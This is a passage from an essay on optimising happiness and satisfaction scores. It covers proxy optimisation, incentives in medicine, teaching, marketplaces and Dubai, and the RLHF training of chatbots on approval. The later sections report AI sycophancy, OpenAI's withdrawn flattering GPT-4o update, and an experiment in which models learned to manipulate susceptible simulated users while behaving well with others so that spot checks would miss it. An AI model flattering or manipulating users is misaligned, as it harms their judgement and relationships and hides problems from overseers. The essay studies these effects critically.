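The score has more than doubled, so someone who saw only the scores would think the app had improved greatly, but the benefit to the user has fallen by more than half. She is still better off than if the app had done nothing, and she would gain more if the app could put in more effort, but she would never get more than 45% of the benefit that the same effort could have produced.

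That changes if pleasing her also harms her. Suppose the time she spends being pleased cuts into her sleep, so that the real gain is √*x* − ½√*y*, while the formula for the report stays the same. The app still chooses *x* = 2 and *y* = 8, and the real gain is now zero. If pleasing her did any more harm, she would be better off without the app.

### What is special about happiness reports

A wind gauge is separate from the wind, so an engineer can test it in a laboratory. But when a person reports her happiness, she both has the feelings and produces the number. Anything a system does to change her feelings may also change how she turns them into an answer.

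An AI system could raise a user's reported happiness just by changing how she uses the scale. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, imagines Sam, who reports a happiness of 8 out of 10, has an accident, and reports 8 again two years later. Sam may have recovered his old level of happiness, or he may be less happy than before but have lowered the level of happiness he counts as a 10. Plant calls the second possibility rescaling. A system could encourage rescaling at the other end of the scale by showing a user films about famine and war until she imagined a much worse life as a 0. She might then rate an ordinary evening 7 instead of 6, even though she felt no better.

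Lowering someone's standards is different, because it can change how satisfied she really is. If the app persuades a user to expect very little from her job, she may sincerely judge that the job is going well. A life satisfaction theorist would have to accept this as a gain, or say that her judgement counts only if she reached it without that kind of influence.

People also adapt to changes without any help. *Policy insights from the new science of well being* (2020) describes how the joy of a higher income, a bigger house or a new car wears off, and how people adapt to bad changes too. A system that maximises the evening score may therefore provide a new treat every day rather than one large improvement that users soon stop noticing. But Plant cites evidence that people adapt only partly to unemployment and disability, so helping someone back into work could raise her answers for years.

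Some people will also give high scores to be polite. Someone who likes the app's friendly voice may feel rude giving it a 4, just as a diner may tell a waiter that the soup was lovely. The app can get more of these polite answers by becoming more likeable, even if it doesn't become more useful. This is an obvious risk when developers train AI systems on users' approval. And if people answer according to their current mood, even when the question is about life as a whole, a system that controls the timing can raise scores by asking just after good news.

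### Are happiness scales comparable?

Some economists doubt that happiness scores can be used for comparisons at all, even when nobody is trying to raise them. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, consider surveys in which people choose from a few categories, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Each category covers a range of feelings of unknown width. Suppose 100 people in each of two towns answer as follows.

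| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Town B | 20 | 60 | 20 |

If the categories are worth 0, 1 and 2, both towns average 1. Town A is ahead by 1.9 to 1.6 if "very happy" is really worth 5, but town B is ahead by 0.4 to 0.1 if "not too happy" is really worth −3. We can't tell from the answers alone which values are right.

Bond and Lang show that this problem is general. They re-examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and could reverse the standard results using what they consider plausible assumptions about how happiness is distributed. For example, whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution. The Easterlin paradox, the finding that countries don't become happier as they grow richer, depends on the same choice. Bond and Lang found the same for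 Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods. Their tests also rejected the assumption that different groups translate feelings into answers in the same way.

Plant replies that Bond and Lang show what would follow if people used the scales very unevenly, but not that people actually do. He thinks people have a good reason to use them evenly, because someone who answers a survey usually wants the researchers to understand her. She can't consult the other respondents, so she has to guess how they will read the scale. The obvious guess is that they will treat the steps as equal and the ends as the realistic extremes of happiness. If she privately used a logarithmic scale, like the Richter scale for earthquakes, nobody could work out what she meant.

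He also reviews the evidence, which mostly supports him. When the economist Andrew Oswald asked people to rate their own height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", the ratings correlated at 0.8 with measured height, and the relationship was nearly linear. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik reworked Bond and Lang's analysis and found that, for almost all the variables they studied, reversing the results would require impossible or implausible distortions of the scale.

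For comparisons over time, Plant relies on another study by Kaiser. About 75,000 people reported their wellbeing in successive years and also said whether life had got better or worse. For about 6,000 of them, the two answers contradicted each other. Kaiser assumed that rescaling caused all these contradictions and corrected for it. None of the usual findings changed direction, so higher income still went with higher wellbeing, and unemployment with lower wellbeing.

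Comparisons between people are harder to check. Researchers often give everyone the same description of a fictional person's life and ask how satisfied that person is. If people agree about the life but give different numbers, they are using the scale differently. In one such study of European countries, correcting for these differences moved Denmark from first to third place and shifted countries' scores by an average of about 0.2 on a five-point scale. A shift of that size might reorder countries with similar scores, but it wouldn't make very satisfied countries look very unsatisfied. However, the method assumes that people agree about the fictional life, and they may not. About 30% of Germans thought that one fictional widower was satisfied or very satisfied, while 20% thought he was dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. They may have disagreed about his life rather than used the scale differently.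 Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, who ran a pilot study with 128 people, describe the evidence on comparability as "critically scarce".

Plant's case seems stronger than Bond and Lang's for ordinary surveys. An imperfect scale can still show that unemployment is bad for people, and nobody has shown that respondents distort it as much as Bond and Lang's reversals would usually require. But his defence is weaker for a score that an AI system is trying to raise. It assumes that people answer in order to be understood, which isn't true of someone who answers 8 to be left alone. Plant is also right that random errors cancel out in a large average, but they don't cancel out when a system picks the option with the highest score, because it favours options whose errors happen to be positive. And if the system teaches its users to rescale, we can't rely much on evidence that people rarely do so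 on their own.

### When honest answers still mislead

A single happiness question can be a bad target even when everyone answers honestly and uses the scale in the same way. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2020) argue in *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* that such questions don't seem to capture everything people care about. When people face real or hypothetical trade-offs, they don't always choose the option they expect to bring them the most happiness or life satisfaction, and these departures look systematic.

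The paper replies to the economists Frijters, Clark, Krekel and Layard, who propose in *A happy choice* that governments should make wellbeing their goal. The final version omits a passage on Goodhart's law, which Miles Kimball, one of the paper's four authors, published on his blog as *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*. The passage cites an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to choose a higher-income option than to think it would make them happier or more satisfied. This suggests that happiness questions give income less weight than people do. Life satisfaction answers, the passage adds, might also underweight the future and the welfare of people abroad. A government that maximised life satisfaction might then spend too little on education, foreign aid and income support.

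A single question about happiness may work well while nobody is trying to raise the score, because the things it underweights usually improve along with the things it captures. Once a government with a limited budget makes the score a target, it shifts money towards whatever the question overweights. According to the blog post, we can guarantee that a single-question indicator won't backfire only if we are sure it can never rise while overall wellbeing falls.

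The philosopher Neth gives a simple example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020 to study AI alignment. Suppose happiness *x* and beauty *y* are equally valuable, so total value is *x* + *y*, but we can measure only happiness. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, which means each extra unit of either uses twice as many resources as the one before. The best outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, for a total of 4.25. That is much worse than where we began if we started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better if we started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

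Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when everything competes for the same resources, maximising a proxy eventually drives whatever it leaves out to its lowest possible level. Neth adds that this does harm in the long run if we already have some unmeasured good whose complete loss would be worse than leaving things as they are. That condition seems likely to hold for most people, who already have some friendship and knowledge that an evening happiness score only partly measures.

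A hedonist can dispute some of this. Benjamin and colleagues judge the happiness question by what people would choose, but people may choose more money because they overestimate how much they will enjoy it. In that case, the wrong weights are in their choices rather than in the happiness question. But a hedonist has the same worry about life satisfaction questions. The answers may give too much weight to pride in a career and too little to the boredom of the working day, so a system that maximised them could leave people miserable despite being proud of their careers.

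### Compared with what?

None of this shows that we should stop measuring happiness. Benjamin and colleagues want governments to collect the data routinely, and object only to treating it as ready to compete with established economic indicators. *Measuring Self-Reported Well-Being* likewise advises researchers to be cautious with the answers, especially in experiments, but considers them useful alongside other evidence about whether a policy works. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* points out that asking about life satisfaction has the advantage of letting people judge their own lives, without presupposing what matters to them.

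An imperfect measure can also be well worth following. Suppose again that reports are noisy, with happiness and noise varying equally, and that a system picks the highest-scoring of 100 activities. The expected true benefit is about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for a perfect measure and 0 for a random choice. According to Arbital, Garrabrant observed that picking the highest score is still the best strategy available in a case like this.

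The alternatives, such as income and watch time, are proxies too. In the example with two levers, suppose the company replaced the happiness question with watch time, and real improvement raised watch time only half as much as it raised the report:

watch time = ½√*x* + 2√*y*.

The app would then put about 0.6 units of effort into real improvement and 9.4 into pleasing. The real gain would be 0.77, compared with 1.41 when the app maximised happiness reports. So a company that is going to maximise something would probably do better with happiness reports than with watch time, as long as the reports are harder to raise without helping anyone.

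Having no target might be better still. If a conscientious designer split her effort evenly because she couldn't tell which half was helping, the real gain would be 2.24. But without a measure, she might not notice that half her effort was doing nothing, or her employer might not pay for the work at all. Whether a bad target is worse than none depends on what people would do without it, which varies a great deal.

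The risk also depends on how intensively the measure is optimised. A government that looks at life satisfaction once a year while choosing between a handful of policies has few chances to pick one that raises the score without improving people's lives, and its officials can notice if something looks odd. An AI system might test thousands of messages on millions of people every evening and keep whichever one raises the average most. That gives it many more chances to make that mistake, so the life satisfaction question could be a poor target for the system even if it is a sensible guide for the government.

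## What happened when hospitals, universities and governments rewarded satisfaction scores?

Hospitals, universities and online marketplaces have tied money or careers to satisfaction scores, and some governments have set targets for them. Their experience is probably the closest human precedent for an AI system trained on approval, though it is weaker evidence than people sometimes claim. To show that rewarding a score made it less reliable, researchers need a separate measure of the outcome and a change in the reward, and they rarely have both.

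### Do satisfied patients get better care?

Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, found that more satisfied patients were more likely to die during the follow-up period, even though satisfied patients are more likely to follow their doctors' advice. They studied 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the past year, using an American national survey that followed each respondent for two years. Patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated their health care overall from 0 to 10. The researchers combined these answers, divided the patients into four groups by satisfaction, and looked at what care they used the following year. They also checked death records for 36,428 of the patients, over an average of 3.9 years.

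The most satisfied group had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay than the least satisfied group. Their health care cost 8.8% more, and their risk of dying was 26% higher, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%. These figures account for differences in age, income, insurance, smoking, health, earlier use of care and other factors. They depend heavily on those adjustments, since the two groups' average costs differed by less than 2% before adjustment.

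Fenton and colleagues suspect that unnecessary care explains the extra deaths. Patients ask for scans and drugs that will do them little good, doctors often agree, and patients like doctors who agree. Some of this care harms them. But the difference in deaths looks too large for this explanation, because the extra care would have to be remarkably dangerous. The forum post *I can or can not get no satisfaction* quotes a comment, apparently from the physician Brenda Sirovich's published response to the study, that the 26% difference in deaths far exceeds the study's more immediate effects, such as the 12% difference in hospital stays. The risk of death also didn't rise steadily with satisfaction. It was 8% and 2% higher in the two middle groups than in the least satisfied group, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

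The main alternative explanation is that seriously ill people rely more on their doctors, appreciate them more, and die sooner. Fenton and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. The most satisfied patients reported better health on average, and the extra risk of death rose to 44% when the researchers excluded patients with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases. These are sensible checks, but the list of eight chronic diseases did not include cancer. A woman with a recent cancer diagnosis who described her health as fair could have stayed in the analysis, and the adjustments might have captured only part of her risk of dying. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence that pleasing patients raises their risk of death.

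Other studies have found better outcomes among more satisfied patients. The review *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites work by Boulding and colleagues, in which patients who were happier with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days. Lis, Patel and Gupta (2015), in *The Relationship between Patient Satisfaction with Service Quality and Survival*, report that their earlier research linked satisfaction to longer survival in several cancers. They worried that patients who felt healthier were both more satisfied and more likely to survive, which would make satisfaction look like a sign of good care even if it wasn't. Confounding can therefore bias the result in either direction.

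None of this shows what happens when doctors gain from high scores, but a 2009 study cited by Fenton and colleagues comes closer. Doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain, although these scans usually do little for the patient. Fenton and colleagues also cite research suggesting that doctors can refuse a request and still satisfy the patient if they take the patient's concerns seriously. Such conversations take longer, so a busy doctor can earn a high score more quickly by ordering the scan.

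American officials eventually acted on a similar worry. The federal Medicare programme bases part of its payments to hospitals on a patient survey, which used to include questions about how well staff had controlled pain. During the opioid crisis, many doctors complained that these questions put pressure on them to prescribe opioids. In 2016 the agency that runs Medicare decided to drop the pain questions from the payment formula, so that no doctor would feel financial pressure to overprescribe. It also said it knew of no studies linking the pain scores to opioid prescribing, so the decision was a precaution and doesn't show that the scores had caused harm.

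### Students' ratings and what students learn

American universities often use student ratings when deciding whom to promote. These ratings are hard to check against what students learn, because students usually choose their professors and professors usually set their own exams. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoids both problems by studying the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam, and for each question, one professor marks every student's answer. All students, including those who go on to study humanities, must then take further courses that build on calculus, so a professor's weaker students can't drop out of the comparison by avoiding the subject.

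The data covered 10,534 students between 2000 and 2007. Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor raised students' results in calculus and in the later courses, then compared these estimates with the professor's average ratings on six questions. On every question, including how much students had learned, professors with higher ratings raised results more in calculus and less in the later courses. The professor whose students did worst in the later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

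The effects are small, however. Professors who were one standard deviation better than average at preparing students for later courses raised results in those courses by only about 5% of a standard deviation. Professors rated one point higher for effectiveness were roughly 0.45 standard deviations worse at this preparation, which works out to a drop of about 2% of a standard deviation in a student's later results. Few students would notice a difference that small. Three of the six negative links between ratings and later results were also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the ratings came from a single course at one rather unusual institution.

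Carrell and West say they can only speculate about the cause. Calculus professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have drilled students on what it covered while others taught the subject more broadly. Students of the more experienced professors did worse in calculus but better in later courses, which fits this explanation. Students who did badly in calculus may instead have worked harder afterwards to repair their grades. In that case, some poor teachers would look good when judged by the later results, and the ratings would be less misleading than they appear.

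In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar result at Bocconi University in Milan. They also used random assignment and judged teachers by their students' performance in later courses. Teachers who did better by this standard tended to get lower ratings. In their 2011 working paper, they estimated an average gap of about 43% of a standard deviation in later performance between students of the best and worst teachers, so choosing teachers by their ratings could harm students' later performance.

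Neither study measured how teaching changed when a university began to reward ratings. The ratings might have been poor guides to later learning even if nobody's career had depended on them. They still carried some information. At the Air Force Academy, students gave high ratings to professors who got them through the exam, but they could not yet know how they would cope with aeronautics two years later. A professor who wants promotion has an obvious reason to concentrate on results students can see when they fill in the form or, as Carrell and West point out, to mark generously and cut difficult material.

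### Why nearly everyone gets five stars

Online marketplaces record millions of ratings over many years, so researchers can study how ratings change. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) examined a site where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. Employers gave a perfect five stars on 33% of contracts in 2007 and 85% in 2016. Average ratings also rose in their data from four other marketplaces, including one for renting homes.

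Some of the rise could be genuine, since the site may have attracted better workers or become better at matching them with employers. To separate this from falling standards, Filippas and colleagues compared the star ratings with the comments that employers wrote alongside them. They trained a model on early comments to predict how many stars went with a given text, then applied it to later ones. Between 2006 and 2016 the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but judging by the comments it should have reached only 4.25. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the increase was inflation:

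(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%.

The exact share is uncertain. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. The fall in standards is clear even without a model, because employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

In what was nearly an experiment, the site also asked employers for a time to give a second rating, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who said "definitely not", 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Over about nine months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly.

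In March 2015, the site announced that it would publish each worker's average private rating. It updated this average only after every five new ratings, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which score. The private ratings began to rise immediately, although the tone of the written comments changed little. Employers had little reason to fear revenge, because workers could rarely identify them. They probably gave higher ratings because they didn't want to damage someone's chances of finding work.

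Filippas and colleagues describe this choice with a simple model. An employer who has received bad work gives it a good rating anyway if

*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*.

Here *b* is the benefit of telling the truth, Δ*w* is the pay a worker would lose from a bad rating, and *c* is the share of that loss that the employer feels, out of sympathy or fear of complaints. At first the private rating did not reduce workers' pay, so Δ*w* was close to zero and employers had little reason to be dishonest.

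They also describe a spiral, in which inflated ratings make any given score more damaging, which leads raters to inflate further. Their basic model, which has only good and bad ratings, doesn't produce this spiral. Suppose half of all workers succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and employers pay each worker's expected output. If every employer rates honestly, a worker earns 0.68 after a good rating and 0.32 after a bad one, a difference of 0.36. If almost all employers give good ratings regardless, a good rating carries almost no information and its holder earns about 0.50. A worker with an honest bad rating still earns 0.32, so inflation reduces the penalty to about 0.18. A spiral needs a scale with more steps, on which four stars can change from praise into a complaint because almost everyone else has five.

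Inflated ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to data from eBay, where most sellers have near-perfect scores, and estimated that after 25 transactions ratings correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time. When even a few complaints are unusual, a buyer can learn a lot from them. So differences between sellers, which are all a buyer needs, may remain informative even if the average stops being a good measure of how satisfied people are. That would still be a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a marketplace is improving, because they need the average.

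### Governments with a happiness target

The marketplace ratings rose without anyone needing to set a target for the average. A government that sets a happiness target also controls many of the conditions under which people report their happiness. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argue against making aggregate happiness the aim of policy. They draw on public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials have interests of their own, such as staying in office. A government that people judge by a happiness figure therefore has an incentive to manipulate it. In *The use of happiness research for public policy* (2012), Frey and Stutzer write that much happiness research instead takes a "benevolent dictator" approach, in which politicians simply pursue people's happiness.

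Frey and Stutzer also raise an objection that would stand even if every official were honest. They argue that maximising happiness reduces citizens to "metric stations" who supply readings but have no say in what happens next. They would rather use happiness research to improve the processes through which people express their preferences.

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, go further and conclude that a national happiness index can no longer be trusted once it has become a policy goal. They expect governments to manipulate the index and citizens to answer strategically. The first prediction is plausible, because a government might be able to raise the score without inventing any numbers, for example by switching the survey from online forms to telephone interviews just before an election. The second seems weaker, because one respondent among thousands can barely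 change a national average and so has little to gain from a strategic answer, although some people might give a low score in protest. An independent statistics office could also make it much harder for ministers to interfere. Frey and Gallus give a good reason to protect a happiness index from the government it is used to judge, but their argument isn't evidence that anyone has manipulated one.

In 2015 the government body Smart Dubai launched the Happiness Meter, which asks people to rate the service they have just used by choosing a happy, neutral or sad face. *Case study*, published by the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, reports that the meter had collected more than 22.5 million votes by the end of 2018 and that the city's score that year was 90%. An official quoted in ACCA's *Smart city* (2019) said that Smart Dubai wanted to reach 95% by the end of 2021. The score for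 2023 was 96%, according to Smart Dubai's *Happiness Meter*. Managers can watch the results in real time, and ITU praises the "healthy competition" between organisations that want to improve their rankings.

These conditions worry Frey and Stutzer, but neither the official figures nor the case study contains evidence that anyone manipulated the scores. Both present the meter as a success, so they are unlikely to include such evidence. The rise may reflect better services, a change in who votes, or a change in which services the meter covers. The official totals don't separate these explanations.

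Changing how votes are weighted can also raise a satisfaction score. Smart Dubai (2019) explained that votes at service centres made up 70% of the 2018 score and votes on digital channels the other 30%. If service centres scored 88% and digital channels 95%, the overall score would be 90.1%. Swapping the weights would raise it to 92.9% without making any customer happier. The change might be justified if people were moving to digital services, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it was manipulation.

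Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves results of Dubai Customer Happiness and Employee Happiness* reports another index, which put customer happiness with the Dubai government at 84%. This index may cover different services and use a different method, so the gap between it and the meter doesn't show that the meter's scores are inflated.

The meter's name is also misleading. CNN reports that people use it to rate their satisfaction with everyday services, and that the number of happy faces determines the city's "happiness score". Someone who has renewed her driving licence in five minutes may sincerely tap the happy face even if she is miserable that day. Even if every response were honest, the government would learn little from a score of 96% about how well people's lives are going, though the score might be a good reason not to change how the licensing office works.

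### When scores and outcomes separate

Satisfaction scores seem to be a better guide when people can judge what matters at the time they answer. A patient leaving hospital can usually tell whether anyone explained what to do at home, and this may well affect whether she has to come back. She is less able to judge whether she needed a scan, and a calculus student can't yet know how he will do in engineering. Here the rating can mislead even if everyone is honest and nobody is trying to raise it.

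How honestly people rate others depends on how a low score affects the person rated. The best evidence comes from the freelance site, where researchers could compare the same kind of rating before and after it began to affect workers' prospects. Keeping raters anonymous did not stop the inflation. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation in ratings of films and restaurants, where a bad review feels less personal.

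The evidence that rewards lead people to pursue higher scores at the expense of outcomes is weaker. The back-pain study fits this pattern, but doctors who were already inclined to order scans may have ended up in practices that paid for satisfaction. Stronger evidence would come from an institution that introduced such payments in some places and not others, then tracked outcomes for patients or students.

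The Air Force Academy could detect its problem only because all its students had to take later courses taught by other people, which gave it a second measure that the calculus professors didn't control. A company that asks its users each evening how happy they are has no such check unless it also finds out months later, by some other means, how they are doing.

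## What do AI systems trained on users' approval do to the people who use them?

Chatbot companies seldom find out how their users are doing months after a conversation. Researchers have recently begun to investigate with randomised trials, in which people use different chatbots, or none, for days or weeks and then answer questions about their loneliness, relationships and wellbeing. In several of these trials, people preferred a chatbot that did them no more good than a less popular one. The differences are mostly small, though, and few of the trials included a group that used no chatbot.

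### How ratings become a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can already write fluent answers, then take three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better.
2. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
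3. The first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The reward model usually learns from the same formula as the wellbeing function that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on pairs of scenarios. If it gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂). In step 3, developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting too far from the original model. If training ran all the way to its optimum, the model would give each answer *y* with probability

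π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where π₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gave it.

When the penalty β is weak, training turns a slight preference among raters into something the model does almost always. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her sister, and the model is at first equally likely to take her side or to tell her that she owes her sister an apology. Raters prefer the first answer 60% of the time, so its score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1, the trained model takes her side 60% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, it does so 98% of the time.

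Raters may well have such a preference, because people like to hear that they are right. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that ratings of single conversations reward whatever seems supportive at the time, which is often agreement. It takes weeks to find out whether the sisters made up or the woman regretted what she did, and by then it is hard to tell which answer was responsible, so training relies on the ratings instead.

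These ratings measure something narrower than happiness, and a rater is often judging answers to somebody else's problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, but not whether users are happy. Research on these chatbots is therefore evidence about optimising approval, and it bears on reported happiness only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, since in both cases a system influences the person whose ratings it is optimised to raise, but it is imperfect because someone can approve of an answer that upset her or dislike one that cheered her up.

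### Early evidence of sycophancy

Researchers were studying sycophancy well before it became a public issue. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. Sharma and colleagues then tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found answers that matched users' opinions, gave way when users disputed a fact, and copied users' mistakes. They also found that, in the comparisons developers use for training, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it agreed with the user's views.

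Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models directly on feedback from users simulated by another language model. The models reliably learned to manipulate users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so a developer who checked a few typical conversations would probably have noticed nothing. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to manipulate people, but not how often real people would reward manipulation.

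### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users, and by OpenAI's account it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

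The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 0.5 less than an honest one on the main signal, and three new changes each favour flattery by 0.2. The honest answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher with all three, so testing the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

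OpenAI says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, since it can favour more agreeable answers. That is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the thumbs-up signal, which would have shown how much the signal contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and their ratings and usage looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks and released the update because users liked it. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account measures what the update did to anyone's life, so we need experiments for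 evidence of that.

### Advice from a chatbot that takes your side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. These figures come from the preprint. The study appeared in *Science* in March 2026, as HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reported.

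That 51% partly reflects how the researchers chose the posts. Readers had condemned the writer of every post, so any disagreement with the readers counted as excessive approval, and a model that answered erratically would also have scored badly. The comparison on general advice doesn't have this problem, but it leaves out answers that took no clear side, so only 885 of about 3,000 answers counted for a typical model.

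Sycophancy is also easy to confuse with good listening. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies to begin by showing that the writer had listened, and a common measure of social sycophancy then classed almost all of them as validating. Cheng and colleagues counted explicit endorsements of the user's actions, which probably avoids most of this confusion.

They then ran two experiments on sycophancy. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most readers thought they were in the wrong, and read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how people who got sycophantic responses differed from those who didn't.

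| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | about 9% higher | about 9% higher |

People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. So a company that trained on their ratings would favour the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise.

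It is less clear whether sycophancy also made people's own lives worse. Many people would be better off after making up with a friend, though some friendships are not worth repairing. The experiments also measured what people intended to do just afterwards, not whether they apologised. And since everyone in the second experiment talked to a chatbot, the non-sycophantic one may have caused part of the gap between the groups by talking people into feeling guilty.

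### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most harm there.

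After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the chatbot more helpful and were in a better mood than people who used the neutral one. But over the three weeks they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation). They spent just as much time with others and their emotional wellbeing was no different, so a hedonist needn't count the lower satisfaction as a loss.

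Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, this gap was 0.13 points. The gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction, which fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't vary the gap separately.

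The satisfaction result also came from a measure the researchers had listed in advance as exploratory. Of their four main outcomes, only where people would turn for advice showed a clear difference. People who used the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it as to ask friends and family. They felt no less understood by other people, and showed no clear change in intellectual humility or in how highly they rated themselves.

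In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Most people therefore chose the style that had produced no measurable gain in wellbeing over the neutral one in three weeks.

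### Do people go on wanting a chatbot that they like less?

In addiction, people can want something more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested whether friendly chatbots have this effect.

The researchers first found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or sharing personal details. They then replaced the model's activity at some point, *h*, with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is this direction. At λ = 1 the model was very warm, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. Using five values of λ gave them five versions of the model, which differed mainly in how much they sought a relationship.

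They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people given relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with those given relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation (0–100) | +4 |
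| Mood after a conversation, in percentage points | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended, in percentage points | +6.0 |
| Desire for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

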